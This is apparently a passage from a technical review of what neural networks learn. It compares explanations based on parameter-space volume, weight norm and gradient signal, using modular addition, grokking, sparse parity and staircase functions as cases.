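A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, but a network can use circles instead of factors. On the circle with frequency 20, neighbouring symbols differ by 3, because 20 × 3 is one more than 59. A unit that responds to part of this circle might be active for 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23. On the circle with frequency 12, neighbours differ by 5, and a unit might be active for 7, 12, 17, 22 and 27. Only 17 is in both groups. Real units respond to wider arcs, so a network needs more than two circles to single out one symbol.

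McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with p. By their formula, when p = 59, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. For a p a hundred times as large, nine are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew logarithmically, whether attention was constant or ordinary.

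*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise in practice. The claim is based on the observation that a typical unit in the first hidden layer receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the two waves are always in step, the units for one frequency together represent the Pizza's averages, which fill a disc. Otherwise, they represent the positions of a and b separately, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the Clock's single circle of summed angles.

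To see which arrangement networks learn, the researchers trained 2,812 networks, 703 of each of four types. Two types were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two types had no attention, and one added the embeddings while the other concatenated them.

The researchers recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs lay mostly near the line a = b, which indicates that the waves are in phase. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two distributions differed by about 0.02 to 0.03. The two types of network without attention differed by 0.26 to 0.29. In the earlier work's published example of a Clock network, the first-layer signals for one frequency formed a disc, as they did in the published Pizza network.

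This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are similar in the first hidden layer, but it doesn't fully establish that the Clock is absent. The theorem assumes that each signal is a sum of separate waves, which excludes the products that the Clock needs. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well such sums fit real units. McCracken and colleagues found that the sums fit the vast majority of units, but the later work reports that a few units in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication.

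The older tests still partly separate the two kinds of transformer. Their gradient symmetry differed by 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the two types without attention. The researchers trained the transformers with different learning rates and penalties on large weights, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) describes a mixture in both architectures, with Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the scores. The original work also proposed that some circles in a network could work as Clocks and others as Pizzas, and in one network with ordinary attention it found a Pizza-like pattern that faded during training. The evidence therefore points to a difference of degree, and the disagreement is partly about how large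 a difference must be to count as a separate algorithm.

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn other group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that these networks use a generalization of the Clock. Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which generalize sets of numbers that share a remainder. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) have since worked towards a unified account. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will describe the circuits for every group.

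### Which frequencies a network learns

Two networks can use the same algorithm with different frequencies. He et al. show how the starting weights help determine which frequencies a network uses. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on every sum modulo 23. Each unit learned a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies.

At the start, a unit's random weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the unit's incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the misalignment between the two waves. When the weights are small, training changes the strengths at approximately these rates:

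rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

The misalignment also shrinks towards zero. Stronger and better-aligned frequencies grow faster, which increases their lead. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, α is √2 times β for each, and one starts 10% stronger. When the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, so the lead has increased from 10% to 1,000%. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency draws a ticket at the start. They prove that the best-aligned frequency wins when all start with equal strength, assuming small starting weights, a complete dataset and units that square their inputs.

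This lottery happens within each unit, so a wide network can still contain every frequency. Networks with trained embeddings usually keep only a few. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) reports that frequencies with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient were more likely to survive.

The dominant frequencies also depend on the training data. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces them to statistics of the training examples, which determine the largest terms in the gradient.

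When p is prime, every frequency has the same total volume. Multiplying every symbol by 3, for instance, changes a network's frequencies but keeps every correct sum correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). This only relabels the symbols, and the distribution of random starting weights doesn't depend on the labels. If the training set contains every sum, ordinary training doesn't depend on them either, so each frequency should appear equally often over many runs. The volume hypothesis correctly predicts this, but so would any explanation that doesn't depend on the labels.

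Volume is of little use for predicting which frequencies a single run will learn. For p = 59, the 118,755 possible sets of five frequencies, chosen from the 29 available, fall into 4,095 families of 29. Relabelling the symbols can turn any set into any other in its family. Volume may differ between families, but all sets within a family have equal volume, so volume can't predict which of them a run will learn. The starting weights contain information about which set the run will learn, because they determine the run's basin of attraction.

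A composite modulus such as 66 would provide a better test, because some frequencies divide the symbols into exact groups and no relabelling can turn these frequencies into the others. McCracken and colleagues found that networks of every architecture they tested learned these frequencies more often. If solutions using these frequencies also occupied more parameter-space volume, that would support the hypothesis.

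The number of frequencies a network learns could also test the volume explanation. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn about p/2 frequencies, but adding trained embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. The volume explanation would have to predict this drop without using the results of training.

### How many units take part

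Networks can also spread the same algorithm over more or fewer units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only the rule for updating the weights. With the standard rule, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 units out of 256, meaning that its outgoing weights were as concentrated as if 154 units had equal weights and the rest had none.

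They then rescaled the gradients so that every unit in the layer received a gradient of the same size. This raised the effective size to about 254. Both networks had the same starting weights and training examples, both used waves to compute the sum, and their final training losses differed by only a few percent. Test accuracy was slightly lower with rescaling, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%. A measure that also accounted for how active each unit was rose from 34% to 81% of the layer.

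The update rule does not affect how much of the starting distribution each kind of circuit fills, so total volume can't explain why one rule gives a concentrated circuit and the other a spread-out one. The effective size varied little between seeds, so the difference between the rules was not due to chance.

The result counts less against the version of the hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose prefer, in which volume determines only which of several separate low-loss regions a network ends up in. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network from the standard rule to the new one, its circuit spread out while its test accuracy stayed above 95%. The two circuits may therefore lie in one connected low-loss region.

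### What a volume prediction would need

What the volume hypothesis predicts for modular addition depends on which differences count as differences in mechanism:

| Networks differ in | Prediction from total volume |
|---|---|
| Abstract algorithm | No choice to predict if all the networks share one |
| Clock or Pizza | Shares of runs that follow the ratio of their volumes |
| Set of frequencies, for prime p | Equal shares for sets that relabelling turns into one another |
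| Effective number of units | The same mix of circuits under every update rule |

The most useful comparison is between the Clock and the Pizza, because symmetry doesn't determine the result in advance. Testing the prediction would require measuring the volumes of both mechanisms in one architecture, with the same training set, starting distribution and loss. The losses need to match because the Pizza gives weaker scores to some input pairs, so a Clock and a Pizza with weights of similar size may have different losses. Researchers would also need a rule for classifying networks that mix the two mechanisms.

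No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest work tracks the learning coefficient during training. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a LessWrong post about a hackathon project, estimates the coefficient for a single-layer network. *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking* tracks the coefficient in a network that learns addition and multiplication together. Cullen and colleagues' study of addition modulo 53 concerned memorizing and generalizing solutions, not two ways of generalizing.

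Varying the attention rate would precisely test whether volume predicts the mechanism. If it does, Clock's volume should overtake Pizza's at the attention rate where training runs produce the two equally often, and the two crossover points should shift together as width changes. The switch should also be very abrupt. A transformer of width 128 has roughly 210,000 weights, so a 1% difference in the radius of the low-loss region would change its volume by a factor of about 10^900. Unless the two volumes changed by nearly the same factor as the rate rose, both mechanisms would appear only within a tiny range of attention rates. If both appeared over a wide range, that would be evidence that training does not sample them in proportion to volume.

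The measurement would have to include total volume, since a mechanism that works with more sets of frequencies occupies more separate regions of parameter space. But this effect is probably small. If Clocks used three circles and Pizzas used five, Pizzas would have about 32 times as many possible sets of frequencies, which is negligible compared with a factor of 10^900.

Even if volume correctly predicted which algorithm a network learns, weight size could still explain the result. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, compare a circular arrangement of the answers with one that spreads them as far apart as possible. For p = 97, the circle needs two dimensions and the other arrangement needs 96. Spreading the answers out reduces the loss by an amount that stays bounded as p grows, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to p. Weight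 decay above a small threshold therefore favours the circle. This could explain why networks learn circles, but Clock and Pizza both use them, so explaining which of the two a network learns would require comparing the weight penalties of the complete circuits.

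## Weight decay and the cost of a circuit

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy that occurs when a network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one. Both solutions fit the training data and appear in the same run, which makes grokking useful for comparing explanations of what networks learn. One explanation is that memorising requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

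### Three phases of training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After identifying its final algorithm, which adds angles on circles of five frequencies, they looked for traces of it earlier in training using two measurements. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the network's output. "Excluded loss" is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

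| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, but the network did not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly |

The network had therefore built the adding circuit well before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when the memorising circuit, which interfered with the answers to new sums, faded. Chughtai and colleagues report the same three phases for other group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

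The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues took this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. Their networks also took much longer to grok with weaker decay, and never grokked without decay or some other form of regularisation.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training minimises

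total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the prediction loss keeps falling as the correct answer's lead over the others grows. This pushes the weights up, while decay pulls them down.

Suppose a generalising circuit can produce a certain lead with a squared norm of 300, and a memorising circuit needs 400 for the same lead. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the network already fits the data.

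Grokking also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly. To show this, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two lookup tables, one right on all inputs and one right only on the training inputs, and trained the strength of each by gradient descent. They saw grokking when the generalising table was more efficient but was learned more slowly. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally fast, test loss fell at once. The theory doesn't explain why generalising circuits develop more slowly in real networks.

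### A critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so the weight norm it needs should rise with the size of the dataset. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer on new examples, so the norm it needs should stay the same. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which the generalising circuit, rather than the memorising one, needs the smaller norm.

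To measure the weight norm each algorithm needs, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large datasets, keeping those whose output came almost entirely from the adding algorithm. For a given output score, the weight norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. The norms varied considerably between seeds, perhaps because some sets of frequencies need a smaller norm than others.

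The theory also predicted "ungrokking". If a network that has learned to add continues training on a small enough subset of its data, memorising that subset takes smaller weights than adding does, so weight decay should push the network back to memorising. Networks trained on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 did lose their ability to add when the researchers cut the dataset. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but these networks were only trained on fewer of the same examples.

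Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the generalising and memorising circuits and only moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". This depends on how the weight-decay penalty for each circuit grows with its output. Suppose the network needs 10 units of output, and the penalty for a single unit is 1 from the generalising circuit and 4 from the memorising one. If each penalty grows as the square of the output, the total is 100 when the generalising circuit produces all 10 units, but only 80 when it produces 8 and the memorising circuit produces 2. If each penalty grows as the square root, the total is about 3.2 for the generalising circuit alone and 8.5 for the same split, so using one circuit is better.

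The theory did not determine which case applies to real networks. At least 6 of 200 runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums showed clear semi-grokking, and one of these ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of the theory.

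Another prediction was that the critical dataset size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which has the smaller penalty. After ungrokking, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size were nearly identical across decay strengths. The same was true for most of the other tasks tested.

However, the critical size depended on the starting weights. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples when they started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they started from the weights of a network that could already add. If the critical size depended only on the circuits' costs, it would be the same from either starting point. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect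 which circuits a network learns.

### How weight norm contributes to volume

These results might seem to support weight size over volume as an explanation, but volume measured under a Gaussian prior already penalises large weights, much as weight decay does. If each weight has variance 1, the prior density is proportional to

e^(-(sum of squared weights)/2)

For circuits with squared norms of 300 and 400, the densities are proportional to e^-150 and e^-200. The difference in norm alone therefore makes the first circuit's density e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times the second's.

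The rest of the volume depends on how much each weight can vary without breaking the circuit. Suppose the lower-norm circuit constrains 11 more directions in parameter space than the other circuit, and can vary only 1% as far in each of them. This divides its volume by 100^11, or 10^22, and roughly cancels its advantage. With 15 extra constrained directions, the higher-norm circuit would have about 200 million times as much volume as the lower-norm one. Transformers like those in these experiments have around 200,000 weights, so a dozen directions is a tiny difference.

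The norms in this example include only the weights that each circuit needs. In a random sample from the posterior, the unused weights vary as much as they do under the prior, so 200,000 of them would add about 200,000 to the sum of squares. Weight decay without noise shrinks those weights to zero. It moves the weights toward the point of highest posterior density, not the region with the most posterior probability.

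*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) analyses this process for very weak decay. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without decay, until it reaches a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. It then drifts along that set towards a smaller norm, over a time proportional to 1/α. The analysis includes no noise, so wider regions do not attract the network, but the analysis still predicts a delayed improvement on test data.

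In practice, the delay seems to depend less steeply on decay. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes Kataria's (2026) sweep of 384 training configurations, in which the fitted time to grokking was proportional to α^-0.64. Halving the decay would lengthen the delay by about 56% rather than double it. Kataria also found a sharp boundary, near a decay strength of 1, between configurations that grokked and those that did not, which the theory of circuit efficiency does not predict by itself.

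Volume can also explain a critical dataset size. Suppose that each memorised example removes 10% of the remaining volume available to memorising networks, while generalising networks fill 10^-60 of parameter space regardless of dataset size. Memorising networks then have more volume up to about 1,300 examples, and generalising networks have more beyond that. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) develops an explanation of this kind, in which training behaves like Langevin dynamics and entropy, the logarithm of volume, drives the move to the generalising solution. Ungrokking therefore doesn't show whether norm or volume is responsible.

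The effect of decay strength is better evidence. Halving the variance of the prior raises the norm advantage in the example from e^50 to e^100 but doesn't change the number of constrained directions. If training selected circuits by volume, stronger decay should generally shift the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues found almost no shift, which favours norm as the explanation. The argument is only rough, because the norms of both circuits also change with the decay, and the experiment did not measure volumes. The networks also trained on the whole dataset at every step, without the random batches that might have helped them sample by volume.

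### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, which is the main difficulty for explanations based on it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained two-layer networks by plain gradient descent on the squared error, with no regularisation. They still grokked, and their weight norms began to rise as test accuracy improved. Adding weight decay sped up grokking and made it possible with less data.

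Gromov also wrote down weights that solve modular addition using waves, and found that training with either plain gradient descent or AdamW produced weights of approximately this form. Networks therefore don't need explicit weight decay to learn this kind of algorithm.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also found grokking without weight decay and with a rising weight norm in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They attribute the delay to slow feature learning. In their account, the network first fits the data using its random starting features, much as a very wide network does, and only later changes them.

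To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant lengthens the delay because the output can change a lot while the features barely change. A small constant removed the delay, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Changing the constant doesn't affect the starting norm or which answer a given set of weights ranks highest. The total volume of each function, defined by its answers, therefore stays the same too, so neither norm nor total volume can explain the change in the delay.

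*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the need for regularisation in Nanda and colleagues' networks to rounding errors. With the usual classification loss, training keeps scaling up a network's scores after every answer is right. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 10^-7 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct answer's score leads by about 16, the computer therefore calculates a loss of exactly zero, and the correct answer stops contributing to the gradient. If this happens on enough examples, learning stops before the network generalises.

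Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked on three standard tasks without regularisation, and their norms rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without the usual delay. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough to avoid numerical errors.

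These experiments show that the total norm doesn't have to fall, but they don't directly measure how much weight norm each circuit needs. Without decay, nothing removes weights left over from random initialisation or memorisation, so a network's total norm can rise even if its new circuit needs less norm than the old one. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may similarly tend towards efficient circuits even without decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

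### Margin maximisation

One such preference is for a large margin. The margin is the smallest gap, across the training examples, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by eight, so margins can be compared only between networks with the same weight norm. Finding the largest margin for a given norm is equivalent to finding the smallest norm that gives a margin of 1. Theoretical results for networks with this scaling property suggest that long training on a classification loss tends towards such solutions, even without weight decay.

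Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, ask when every minimum-norm solution generalises. They represent a task as a table in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, such as the table for addition modulo q, and show the network a random fraction of the cells. For addition and other operations with the same basic structure (finite abelian groups), they prove that the test accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as the table grows.

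The proof first builds a network that gets the whole table right, using the group's equivalent of waves. A minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than this network. Networks within that limit can produce so few substantially wrong tables that the visible cells almost certainly rule them all out. By contrast, no method can reliably fill in the hidden cells of a random table from the visible ones.

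This is a strong argument that a small norm can favour generalisation, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. The proof uses waves to show that a low-norm solution exists. It doesn't show that every minimum-norm solution uses waves. Tan and colleagues' calculation, in which weight decay favours a circular arrangement of the answers, gives a more direct prediction about what networks learn. Neither result determines whether the Clock or the Pizza has the smaller norm.

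The experiments by Gu and colleagues also don't show that training reaches a minimum-norm solution. The group trained 30 networks on addition modulo 97 with the rows, columns and symbols shuffled, which makes the table look irregular. All 30 generalised, whereas 24 networks trained on tables without this hidden structure did not. Shuffling changes neither the norm nor the volume of any solution, so the norm and volume explanations both predict that shuffled addition is as learnable as ordinary addition.

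The prediction also depends on how one measures the size of the weights. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) penalises the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares, to imitate the bias of the Adam optimiser. A circuit with one weight of 3 has a smaller sum of squares than a circuit with sixteen weights of 1 (9 versus 16), but it receives the larger penalty if only the largest weight counts.

### Volume at a fixed norm

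The clearest way to separate norm from volume is to compare volumes among networks with the same norm. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports this comparison for a one-layer transformer trained on half of all sums modulo 67. It uses a Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

The researchers first allowed each weight to vary within fixed limits and counted all values equally, so small weights had no built-in advantage. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume generalised well. Networks trained with AdamW were far from this state while they were memorising, and approached it only after a long delay. The researchers compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to settle into a stable arrangement, and which then relaxes slowly.

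They then fixed the norm at 30. The most common low-loss networks still generalised, so this result cannot be due to a difference in norm. AdamW now stayed close to the maximum-volume state throughout training and showed almost no grokking. The difference in generalisation between that state and the trained networks shrank but did not disappear.

The experiment suggests that volume explains where training ends up, but not where it goes first. The researchers also found no dip in volume between the memorising and generalising states, so the delay does not seem to come from passing through a rare intermediate state. They suggest instead that the delay occurs because gradients become very small once the training loss is low. However, their map describes each network by only two numbers, so it could miss barriers between particular solutions.

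They also built an optimiser that adds noise and pushes the network away from training losses it has already visited. With it, they found networks that generalised with a norm of about 175, almost six times the fixed value in the other experiment. This is evidence against the idea that networks generalise only when their norm lies in a narrow range. The result doesn't show that the adding circuit itself needed a large norm, because noise can also enlarge weights that the circuit doesn't use.

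*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* proposes entropy as a better measure of efficiency than norm, since a circuit that uses few units leaves the other weights free to vary. But its experiment measured the volume of networks with a given test accuracy, not the volume of networks that implement a given circuit. To test the claim about circuits, an experiment would have to fix both the norm and the loss, then sort the sampled networks by circuit.

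## How gradient signal decides what is learned

Gradient signal may also explain which mechanism a network learns. Training can strengthen a circuit only if the gradient of the loss points towards it, and for some functions that gradient is extremely weak at the start. The standard test case is sparse parity, which is easy to describe but slow to learn.

### A small amount of information that is hard to find

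In sparse parity, each input is a list of n random bits, written as +1 or -1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits matter. If six of 50 bits matter, there are 15,890,700 possible sets, so identifying the right one takes about 24 bits of information. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 34 examples, there is a 99.9% chance that only the right set is left.

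The hard part is finding the relevant bits, because a partly correct guess is no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the relevant bits are 1 to 6 and the guess is 1 to 5 and 7. Multiplying the guess by the label gives x6x7, since bits 1 to 5 appear twice and cancel out. That product is +1 on exactly half of all inputs, so the guess agrees with the label half the time, just as it would if all six bits were wrong.

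This leads to a lower bound for any method that learns only from averages over the data. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average to within a tolerance τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them, and an uninformative answer rules out only those.

With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 sets, so the learner needs about 1,600 queries. Estimating each average that precisely takes about 10,000 examples, for a total of around 16 million examples. With a looser tolerance, the learner needs fewer examples per query but more queries, so the total stays the same. For fixed k, this total grows as n^k. Doubling the input to 100 bits raises the information needed from 24 bits to 30, but multiplies the number of candidate sets by 75.

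A gradient is an average over examples, so the bound also applies to gradient descent with limited precision. It doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which treats the examples as a system of equations. Gaussian elimination needs only about n examples, but it fails if even a few labels are wrong.

### Why parity matters for volume

A sparse parity has a short description, but random networks almost never compute one. A random network responds to all 50 input bits to a similar degree, whereas this parity depends on only six. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the probability that a random network correlates substantially with a sparse parity falls exponentially with the number of input bits, n. The coding bound allows this because it sets only an upper limit on a simple function's volume.

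A small prior volume doesn't rule out a large posterior probability. With enough training examples, the other functions that fit them may have even less volume than the parity. Volume could then correctly predict which function training reaches, but not how long training takes. Guessing weights at random would take a number of draws that grows exponentially with n.

### Hidden progress

SGD is much faster than that. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, including standard two-layer networks and versions with a single unit, on parities with k = 2 to 4 relevant bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of loss function, starting distribution and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least one step size solved the task in at least a fifth of runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit. In most cases,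 accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

A single ReLU unit shows where the signal comes from. Suppose it takes 51 bits, each +1 or −1, all its weights start at 1, and training rewards outputs that agree with the label. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. The gradient for weight i is the average of label × x_i over all input strings, counting strings that leave the unit inactive as zero.

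The label is the product of six relevant bits. Multiplying it by x_i gives a product of five bits if bit i is relevant and seven if it is irrelevant. Both products are slightly correlated with whether most bits are +1, but the correlation is stronger for the product of five, so the gradient is about 0.000073 for a relevant weight and 0.000008 for an irrelevant one. A single example adds noise of about 0.7, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 100 million examples. But averaging the gradient over those examples identifies all six relevant bits at once, without testing any set of six.

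Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. They use it to prove that SGD can learn parities in a two-layer ReLU network when k is even, the network starts from a special random-sign initialization, and each batch has about n^k examples. In their experiments, SGD also succeeded with one example per batch and with other initialization distributions, neither of which the proof covers.

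They explain the sudden rise in accuracy with a simpler network that multiplies k weighted sums, each containing one relevant bit. If all the relevant weights start at 1, each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, which is w^5 for k = 6, where w is their shared value. The weights reach only 1.19 halfway through the time they take to diverge and 1.78 after 90% of it, then grow without limit in the last 10%. Accuracy stays near chance until the relevant weights stand out from the many irrelevant ones.

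The weights show progress during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. Over t steps, a consistent gradient moves a weight a distance proportional to t, while random noise moves it only in proportion to √t. The largest distance rose while the loss was flat, and it rose differently when they trained on noise. Like the progress measures in grokking, this distance shows a circuit forming before the network's accuracy changes.

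### Evidence against random search

A long plateau followed by sudden success might suggest that SGD wanders until it happens to find the answer, as Langevin dynamics could. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this explanation:

- A random search sometimes succeeds early, and its first step is the most likely moment of success. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start.
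- Training time depended mainly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches took similar times.
- Running r random searches in parallel would find the answer about r times as fast. Networks with up to three million hidden units did not get a speed-up of this kind.
- For larger n, training time grew faster than the original power of n, which exhaustive search over the sets would not do.

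These results weaken one argument for the claim that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues suggested that training favours functions with large volumes because a search finds common outcomes first. With sparse parity, however, training amplifies a weak signal and reaches a function that random networks almost never compute. This doesn't refute the claim itself, because the results concern how training reaches a solution.

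Volume may still predict when a fixed training set is large enough for a network to learn sparse parity. *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, which Mingard co-authored, applies a Bayesian theory to this task. For networks trained with Langevin-type noise, it reports a sharp switch from high to low error as the dataset grows. The basic theory captured the start of learning, but the boundary it predicted was too gradual and in the wrong place. A version with one extra set of variables closely matched the observed boundary and reproduced the finding that moderate noise reduced the amount of data needed. For this kind of training, a calculation based on the posterior can therefore predict whether a network learns the parity.

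### Staircase functions

Some functions that depend on the same bits are far easier to learn than parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare

x1x2x3 and x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The single product is uncorrelated with each individual bit, so training gets almost no early signal. The sum is correlated with x1 from the start. Once the network responds to x1, the term x1x2 makes x2 easier to detect, and then x1x2x3 makes x3 easier to detect. Functions of this kind are called staircases because each term is a step towards the next.

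A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new variable. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 has the property, but x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 doesn't, because x3x4 adds two new variables at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for a very wide two-layer network to learn a function from a number of examples proportional to the input size d. They assume that the number of relevant variables is fixed and that training uses each example only once. The property is also sufficient, except for special choices of the terms' coefficients. Their 2021 work showed only that deep, sparsely connected networks could learn staircases with an unusual training method.

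Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to functions whose terms can add several new variables at once. The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap - 1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. The table applies this formula to six relevant bits out of 50, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

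| Target function | Leap | Steps for SGD | Examples for methods with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 310 million | 16 billion |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | 2,500 | 16 billion |
| x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 1 | 50 | 16 billion |

The conjecture covers fully connected networks trained on a new example at every step, with squared error and initial weights that have no preferred direction. The inputs must be independent random bits or Gaussian numbers, and the target function can depend on only a few of them. The conjecture again has exceptions for special coefficients. The proof covers only a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth units, trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights.

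Experiments suggest that the pattern holds more widely. Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a network together on a sum of four products, which used 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 input bits. The network learned the products one at a time, and the error dropped with each one and plateaued in between. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that learns to imitate two ReLU units. According to the paper, the direction midway between the two units has a leap of 1 and gives a clear signal at the start, whereas the direction that separates them has a leap of 2 and a weaker signal, so the network learns it later.

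Volume alone does not easily explain why SGD learns staircases so fast. The three functions in the table depend on the same six bits, and the full staircase has more terms than the single product, yet by this formula SGD learns the staircase about six million times as fast. No one appears to have measured the functions' volumes, but the terms that speed up learning do so by changing the gradient during training.

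### When two features fit equally well

The order of learning can also affect the final mechanism. If a network can get the right answers from either of two input features, the one it learns first reduces the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning the other.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, in both trained and untrained networks. In some cases, training made the less favoured feature harder to read, even though that feature predicted every label.

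In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on inputs with two features that predicted the label. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from 16 input bits. The hard feature was parity-like, used another 16 bits and required "exclusive or". Its accuracy was fixed at 90%. To test how much the network relied on each feature, they made the other one uninformative. When the easy feature was 80% accurate, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. A network can therefore favor an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better.

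In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) from its predictivity (how often it gives the right label). They built data from two features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, networks still relied on that feature too heavily when it was right only 85% of the time. In images, enlarging the object that carried a feature had a similar effect.

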